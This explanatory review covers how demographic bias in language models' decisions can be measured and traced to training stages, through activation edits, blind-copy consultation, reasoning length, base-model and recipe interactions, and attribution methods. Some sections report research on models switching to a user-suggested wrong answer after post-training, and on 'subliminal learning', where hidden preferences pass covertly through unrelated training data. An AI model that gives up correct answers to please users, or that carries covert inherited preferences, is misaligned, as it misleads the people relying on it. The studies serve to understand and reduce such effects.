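They computed directions for race and gender at every layer, using Anthropic's invented decision scenarios instead of résumés, and adjusted for how much each activation normally varies. Then, while the model read a résumé, they moved every token's activations to the midpoint between the two groups' averages along each direction, leaving the activations otherwise unchanged. In the two-number example above, the midpoint between the women's score of 0.8 and the men's of −4.2 is −1.7. The edit would change (2, 3), which scores −1.2, to (1.7, 3.4), which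 scores −1.7. A man's prompt would also end up at −1.7, so the model could no longer use that direction to distinguish men's prompts from women's.

After the edit, the gaps were usually below 1 point and always below 2.5. The models' average acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points in the settings that had shown little bias before the edit, so the edit didn't work by making the models accept or reject everyone. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, the scores of Mistral Small 24B and Gemma 2 27B fell by less than half a point. Gemma 3 27B lost 1.1 points and Gemma 3 12B lost 3.7. A cruder edit, which set the position along the direction to zero instead of the midpoint, left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

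The gap nearly vanished when the researchers removed this direction from the model's computation, which is stronger evidence about cause than an internal difference alone. The direction may not represent only race, though. Names can also suggest social class, and the edit would remove any class information that lies along the same direction. But race is the more likely explanation, since the edit also shrank the gap for anonymous résumés that mentioned a historically Black college.

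Some attempts have worked less well. Karvonen and Marks cite research by Nguyen and Tan, who removed race-related information from two smaller models. This reduced the bias by only about half, and the method worked poorly when prompts were worded differently.

The edit would also be risky in medicine, where a model that can't represent a patient's sex might fail to consider pregnancy. It can't show which stage of training produced the preference either, because it removes a direction from the model after training is finished. Applying the same edit to a base model and the assistant trained from it would at least show whether the gaps in both models depend on the same representation.

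### Consulting a copy that has not seen the label

People outside the company can't edit a commercial model's activations, but they can remove the label from its prompt. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor tested whether a model that has seen a person's race and gender can decide as it would have if it had not seen them. They corrected and reused 65 of Anthropic's yes-or-no scenarios. For each, they wrote eight versions covering every combination of four races and two genders, and a ninth that gives no race or gender and uses the pronoun "they".

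They measured the log-odds of a "yes" answer to each labelled version and to the blind one. The table shows the average absolute difference between the labelled and blind versions.

| What the model was told or shown | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No extra instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
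| Consider only a redacted version, shown later in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |
| One of the first three instructions, plus a blind copy's answer | Below 1.34 | Below 3.85 |

A distance of 1.34 would raise the probability of an answer from 50% to 79%, and a distance of 3.85 would raise it to 98%. If the model was already nearly certain, a shift of the same size might change nothing.

These distances include any shift that affects everyone alike, so they don't measure the gaps between groups. Qwen, for example, was more likely to answer "yes" whenever the prompt mentioned race and gender at all. The instructions mostly reduced the differences between groups, even though they moved the answers further from the blind ones, but both models still favoured Black people under all three instructions. In some cases the favoured group switched. In a scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 favoured men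 by 0.67 on the log-odds scale, but favoured women by 1.95 when asked what it would have decided without knowing.

Christian and Mazor found no remaining significant bias for or against any group when they let each model consult a fresh copy of itself that had received only the redacted case. Both models usually adopted the copy's answer. The copy can't be influenced by a label it never receives, so the experiment mainly tests whether the model will defer to the copy. The failure of the other instructions is more informative about the mechanism, because it shows that once the label is in the prompt, the model can't reliably work out what it would have answered without it.

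The researchers wrote the redactions used in the final test. When the models could choose whether to consult a copy, they did so in at most 35% of cases, and almost never when told only not to discriminate. GPT-4.1 never explicitly included the person's race or gender in its calls to the copy, but under the instruction to ignore race and gender, it left gendered pronouns in 33% of those calls, compared with 78% for Qwen.

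### When a model reasons for longer

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so researchers can also measure how much text those steps contain. Calvin Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, used this measure to adapt a psychological test that times how quickly people sort words. People tend to be slower when the sorting rule contradicts a stereotype, for example by pairing women with careers. The models generally wrote more when the material didn't fit a stereotype than when it did.

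The extra text suggests that the associations affect how a model works through a problem, even if it reaches the right answer. But models also reason for longer for reasons unrelated to social groups. *The First Impression Problem* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that a reasoning model forms a preliminary guess as soon as it reads a question, and tends to reflect excessively when its later reasoning conflicts with that guess. An unfamiliar pairing of words could produce such a conflict without any prejudice about the people involved.

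Longer reasoning might even accompany a fairer answer if the model uses it to correct a stereotyped first guess. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones ran the word game by Bai and colleagues on 15 stereotypes, with and without reasoning. On a scale where 0 is neutral and 1 is fully stereotyped, reasoning lowered Claude Opus 4.1's average score from 0.59 to 0.18. GPT-4.1 scored 0.41, and o3, a separate OpenAI model that always reasons, scored 0.13. Reasoning hardly changed the scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B.

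Reasoning did not reduce the models' associations for words unrelated to social groups, such as the link between "cause" and unpleasant things. Apsel and Jones therefore suggest that reasoning leads the models to apply values they learned in training, instead of weakening word associations in general. They also warn that a lower score may reflect better answers on this test, while the bias persists elsewhere.

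Researchers can't tell from the length of a model's reasoning whether it treats people unequally. Two applicants can receive the same decision after 200 and 400 words of reasoning, or different decisions after 300 words each. Reasoning models have shown no demographic gap in some audits, such as one of o3-mini in triage, and clear gaps in others, such as Karvonen and Marks's hiring audit. To link reasoning length to bias, researchers would have to record the length and the decision in the same counterfactual audit, then check whether the cases with the largest differences in length are also the ones where the decision changes.

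## Why a bias can seldom be assigned to one cause

A developer who wants to close a decision gap needs to know which stage of training to change. This can be hard to determine even with complete information, because the effect of one stage may depend on another. In the following invented example, a developer trains two base models (A and B) separately with each of two post-training recipes (1 and 2), and an auditor measures the gap between younger and older applicants in the four resulting assistants.

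| | Recipe 1 | Recipe 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model A | 2 points | 6 points |
| Base model B | 1 point | 1 point |

Moving from B1 (base model B with recipe 1) to A2 (base model A with recipe 2) raises the gap by 5 points, from 1 to 6. If the developer switches the base model first, the gap rises to 2, and the new recipe then raises it to 6, so this order attributes 1 point to the base model and 4 to the recipe. If the developer switches the recipe first, the gap stays at 1, and the new base model then adds all 5 points. The four gaps give no reason to prefer either order.

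Starting from B1, the new base model alone adds 1 point and the new recipe alone adds nothing. The other 4 points appear only when the two are combined, which statisticians call an interaction. Averaging over the two orders in which the changes could be made would assign 3 points to the base model and 2 to the recipe, but that split is only a convention and doesn't predict the result of any change the developer could make. Going back from A2 to base model B removes 5 points, and going back to recipe 1 removes 4. Either remedy works, so the developer can pick the cheaper one without deciding which stage caused the gap.

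A bias could easily arise from an interaction between the base model and the training recipe. Base model A might have learned from its corpus to link age with outdated skills, while recipe 2 trains models to give more weight to dates on a CV. Base model B never learned the link, so the extra weight does no harm. An auditor who tested only base model A before and after recipe 2 would blame the recipe, and one who compared only the two models after recipe 2 would blame the base model.

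The stages of training are also less separate than they appear in the table. Reward models inherit preferences from the language models they are built on, so post-training can introduce preferences from another model's pretraining.

### Swapping fine-tuning data between base models

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) ran an experiment of this kind in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets. Tulu-2 is a collection of conversations between users and an assistant, and Flan combines more than 1,000 language tasks. Each base model was tuned once on the data its own developers had used and once on the data used for the other model. They repeated every combination with three random seeds.

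The researchers measured 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational judgement. One is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences an estimate. To test for it, they asked a model what share of a budget to allocate, either directly or after asking whether it intended to allocate more than 74%. The difference between the two answers gave a score from −1 to 1. Stereotyping was among the 32 biases, but the main analysis compared the models' whole profiles, so it provides little evidence about demographic gaps in particular.

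Models with the same base had more similar profiles than models with the same fine-tuning data. The average distance between two profiles was 1.18 for models that shared a base and 1.33 for models that didn't. It was 1.24 for models that shared fine-tuning data and 1.28 for models that didn't. Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned.

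A study of OLMo and T5 concludes that biases originate mainly in pretraining. Its results support only the narrower claim that the choice of base model mattered more than the choice between the two finetuning datasets. Two models with the same base still differed in their biases almost as much as two with different bases. OLMo and T5 differ in size and architecture as well as pretraining text, so the experiment can't show that the text was responsible.

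The scores before fine-tuning suggest that the base model and fine-tuning interact. One test measured whether a model judges a valid argument by how believable its conclusion is. OLMo's score went from 0.04 before fine-tuning to −0.32 after its original fine-tuning, and T5's went from −0.03 to 0.50. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the fine-tuning data, most OLMo models still scored negative and most T5 models still scored positive. The base model seems to have determined the direction of the bias, but the bias hardly showed until fine-tuning. Some of the change may only reflect more coherent answers after fine-tuning.

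### How random seeds blur the comparison

Some biases varied considerably between seeds, scoring near zero in one run and much higher in another. Averaging over three seeds helped, but the averages still correlated only moderately with the scores of the original fine-tuned models (0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5). Part of the mismatch may arise because Itzhak and colleagues saved money by using a small sample of Flan and a method called LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model.

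Random variation makes interactions especially hard to detect, because the estimate combines four measurements. In the invented example, the interaction is (6 − 2) − (1 − 1), or 4 points. If each gap has a standard deviation of 1 point across seeds, the interaction has a standard deviation of 2 points, so a real interaction of 4 points would be only two standard deviations from zero. Training each combination three times and averaging the results would reduce the interaction's standard deviation to about 1.2 points.

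Repeating the fine-tuning takes fairly little compute, but the pretraining seed matters too, as Yahia and colleagues found with ten versions of one small model. Few developers could afford to pretrain a large model several times just to measure the seed's effect.

### Why studies of the training stages seem to disagree

Yahia and colleagues conclude that post-training largely preserves the stereotypes a model learned in pretraining. Bone and colleagues measured something different, the age gap in hiring, and found that post-training widened it in most of the models they tested, so the two findings can both be right.

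Yahia and colleagues compared the probabilities of sentences, while Bone and colleagues counted choices between applicants. These measures can disagree about whether post-training changed a bias. For example, a model might associate age with poor performance at a strength of 0.5 on the log-odds scale. If the base model gives that association a weight of 0.1 when it compares applicants, an older applicant's log-odds of being chosen fall by 0.05, which lowers an even chance to about 49%. If post-training raises the weight to 0.4, the log-odds fall by 0.2 and the chance drops to 45%. A test of sentence probabilities would show no change, because the association itself is as strong as before.

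Model size may also contribute. Yahia and colleagues tested models with at most 13 billion parameters, while the smallest model in the hiring experiment had 14 billion. But size can't be the whole explanation, since *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* reports a large rise in female characters during post-training of a 7-billion-parameter model.

The studies disagree less when they examine the same trait. For race and gender, Bone and colleagues found small average shifts that came largely from a few models, and Yahia and colleagues found small changes that varied in direction. The clearest shift in hiring was for age, which the patching experiments didn't cover. Running the sentence test and the hiring test on the same Olmo 3 checkpoints would show how much of the remaining disagreement comes from how bias is measured.

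### Greater responsiveness to cues

Post-training might also widen a gap by making a model more responsive to prompt details in general. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without an irrelevant cue that pointed to a wrong answer. Some cues were remarks from the user, such as "I've grown to believe that C is the answer." Others were irrelevant facts or sample questions with wrong answers.

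The study tested seven kinds of cue on the base and post-trained versions of five models, with the same prompts for both. The table shows how many times each version answered correctly without the cue but switched to the suggested wrong answer with it.

| Model | Base version | Post-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | About 5,950 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 | About 5,220 |
| Mistral 7B | 95 | About 5,630 |
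| OLMo 2 7B | 280 | About 7,150 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5,580 | About 3,680 |

The counts partly depend on how many questions a model can answer correctly, because the cue can only overturn answers that were correct without it. For OLMo 2, Gupta and colleagues also report the share of correct answers that the cue overturned, which rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). That model therefore did become more likely to abandon correct answers, and most of the increase came from SFT.

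The experiment included no demographic labels, so it offers only an analogy for decision gaps. If a graduation year or a first name acts like these cues, post-training could widen a gap even if none of its examples mentioned the group. An auditor could test this by adding an irrelevant detail to each application, such as the weekday it arrived. If the effects of the weekday and the label both grew during post-training, general responsiveness would be a likely cause.

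Greater responsiveness to everything can't be the only cause, though. It should widen all kinds of gaps, but the racial gaps in two of the base models that Bone and colleagues studied nearly disappeared after post-training.

Gupta and colleagues attribute susceptibility to cues largely to post-training, while Itzhak and colleagues attribute cognitive biases mainly to pretraining. They disagree partly because Gupta and colleagues compared models before and after post-training, whereas Itzhak and colleagues compared finished models with one another. If every post-training recipe raised a bias by about 50 points, the first comparison would show a large effect of post-training. The second would show almost none, because the recipes would all have similar effects and any variation among the finished models would come from their pretrained base models.

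### Base models that have read assistants' answers

Qwen2.5 was the only model in the cue experiment whose base version followed cues more often than its post-trained version. Gupta and colleagues note that earlier Qwen assistants helped select Qwen2.5's pretraining data and wrote some of it. That may explain why Qwen2.5 differed, but their comparison can't test this explanation.

Other developers also deliberately train their base models on assistant-like text. About 14% of the tokens in Olmo 3's mid-training mixture come from instruction data or written-out reasoning, which Ettinger and colleagues included to prepare the model for post-training. Some of this data was used to fine-tune an earlier assistant, Tulu 3. The filter that selected web pages probably also somewhat favoured pages that resemble an assistant's answers, because the examples of good writing used to train its quality classifier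 included two collections of chatbot conversations.

Developers have a practical reason to include instruction data in mid-training. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the mid-training mixture with instruction data and mathematics performed best overall in its tests. Yet OLMo 2's base version rarely followed misleading cues, so instruction data in mid-training doesn't always make a model follow them, which is the effect Gupta and colleagues suspect in Qwen.

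Text written by AI assistants also gets into pretraining data by accident. *SynthSentry* (2026), which proposes a way to measure this contamination, argues that any large web crawl now probably contains an unknown amount of such text. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) treats davinci-002, an old OpenAI base model, as relatively free of other models' output, but says nobody can assume the same of newer base models such as Llama and Mistral.

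Outsiders can't check any of this for most commercial models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual rating of how much developers disclose, found that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The 2025 edition added new companies and criteria, which may account for some of the fall. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

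### When the data do not resemble the behaviour

Researchers may not be able to find the cause of a bias even with complete access to the training data. Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning examples contain only slightly more female words than male ones, yet the odds of a female character more than doubled at that stage.

Preference data can be especially misleading because its effect depends on the contrast between the preferred and rejected answers. In the preference data for the first OLMo, Thaler and colleagues found that the preferred answers favoured men less than the rejected ones did (an average imbalance of 12.8% compared with 20.4%). Training on this data could therefore make the model write less about men, even though a simple word count would lead one to expect more.

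The connection between training data and behaviour can be far from obvious. In experiments on subliminal learning, researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves owls and have it write only sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on the numbers often picks up the preference and names owls when asked about animals. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes this as one of several kinds of covert influence. Another method transfers a bias by selecting pairs from an existing preference dataset, without writing new data. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) points out that a researcher could trace a behaviour to the right data and still not understand how the two are related.

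It's unclear whether demographic bias spreads this way. The owl experiments concern a harmless preference, and the student usually starts as an exact copy of the teacher. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA. If so, it would matter less to developers who train all of a model's parameters. The possibility still limits what developers can prove by inspecting the data. If they train a model on another assistant's answers, removing every mention of race and gender may not stop the model from acquiring that assistant's preferences.

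### What each research design can establish

Researchers have used six main designs to study bias and its causes. The designs are suited to different questions, so a convincing result from one can't replace results from the others.

| Design | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing a finished model | Whether a label changes the decision | Which stage or data produced the gap |
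| Comparing checkpoints | When the gap changed in that model | Which part of the stage changed it, and whether another base model would respond alike |
| Removing or changing data and retraining | Whether that text affected the gap in that training run | Whether other text could have the same effect |
| Crossing base models with recipes | Whether a recipe's effect depends on the base model | Which data or settings in each one matter |
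| Tracing influence to training examples | Which examples or training steps may have contributed | Whether removing them would have the predicted effect |
| Editing internal activations | Which representations the decision depends on | How training produced them |

Changing a particular text and retraining the model gives the most direct evidence of that text's effect, as in the experiments that swapped pronouns. A finding of no effect is harder to interpret. If news articles and novels each contain enough examples to teach a model the same stereotype, removing either one alone will change nothing, and a researcher who tested them separately would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. The effect appears only when the researcher removes both, which is the reverse of the hiring example.

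Karvonen and Marks's edit nearly removed the hiring gaps, but an edit that works only partly is harder to interpret. Gupta and colleagues identified a direction for each kind of cue, and subtracting it corrected only 7% to 20% of the errors the cues had caused. Other parts of the model could be causing the remaining errors, or the edit could have been too weak to remove the effect.

Tracing methods are meant to identify the responsible data without retraining. *OLMoTrace* (2025) searches a model's entire training data, which is 3.2 billion documents for one OLMo 2 assistant, for passages that match its answer word for word. A match shows that the model was trained on the text, but not that the text caused the answer. Many audits also produce one-word answers, which would match millions of documents. Post-training accounts for only about 0.03% of the training tokens, so most matches will probably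 come from pretraining even if post-training had more influence on the answer.

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, estimate the influence of a whole stage instead. They define the effect of a stage *S* as

*τ*(*S*) = *γ*(*θ*) − *γ*(*θ*₋ₛ)

Here *θ* is the model's final parameters, and *θ*₋ₛ is what they would have been if training had skipped that stage's updates. The function *γ* measures a behaviour, such as the log-probability of a particular answer. For a decision gap, *γ* could be the difference in the log-probability of "emergency room" between a man and a woman with the same symptoms.

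To avoid retraining the model, Zhang and colleagues estimate how each update's effect carries through the later updates, then add up these effects across the stage. They tested this on a Gemma 3 model that they fine-tuned to detect toxic comments. Such a model can learn to treat words about race, gender or religion as signs of toxicity. They divided the fine-tuning into ten parts and estimated which ones had most increased the model's reliance on those words. Retraining without the top three parts reduced that reliance, as the estimates had predicted.

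The method handles interactions poorly because its estimate for two changes together is always the sum of its estimates for each. In the hiring example, undoing the change of base model removes 5 points from A2's gap and undoing the change of recipe removes 4, but undoing both removes only 5. An additive estimate cannot match all three results, because the separate effects sum to 9.

Pretraining is the hardest stage to assess. The method's possible error grows exponentially with the number of later updates, and the method requires a detailed training record, which developers of large models rarely publish. Zhang and colleagues say that its use on large models remains an open question. A model with no pretraining couldn't make the decision at all, so a useful comparison needs a model pretrained on a different corpus.

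Demographic patterns may be difficult to trace even with a full record. Zhang and colleagues planted harmful examples in an image classifier's training data, and their method found the examples more easily when they were concentrated in a few batches than when they were spread evenly through training. Stereotypes in web text are probably spread out too, with a little of the pattern in almost every batch.
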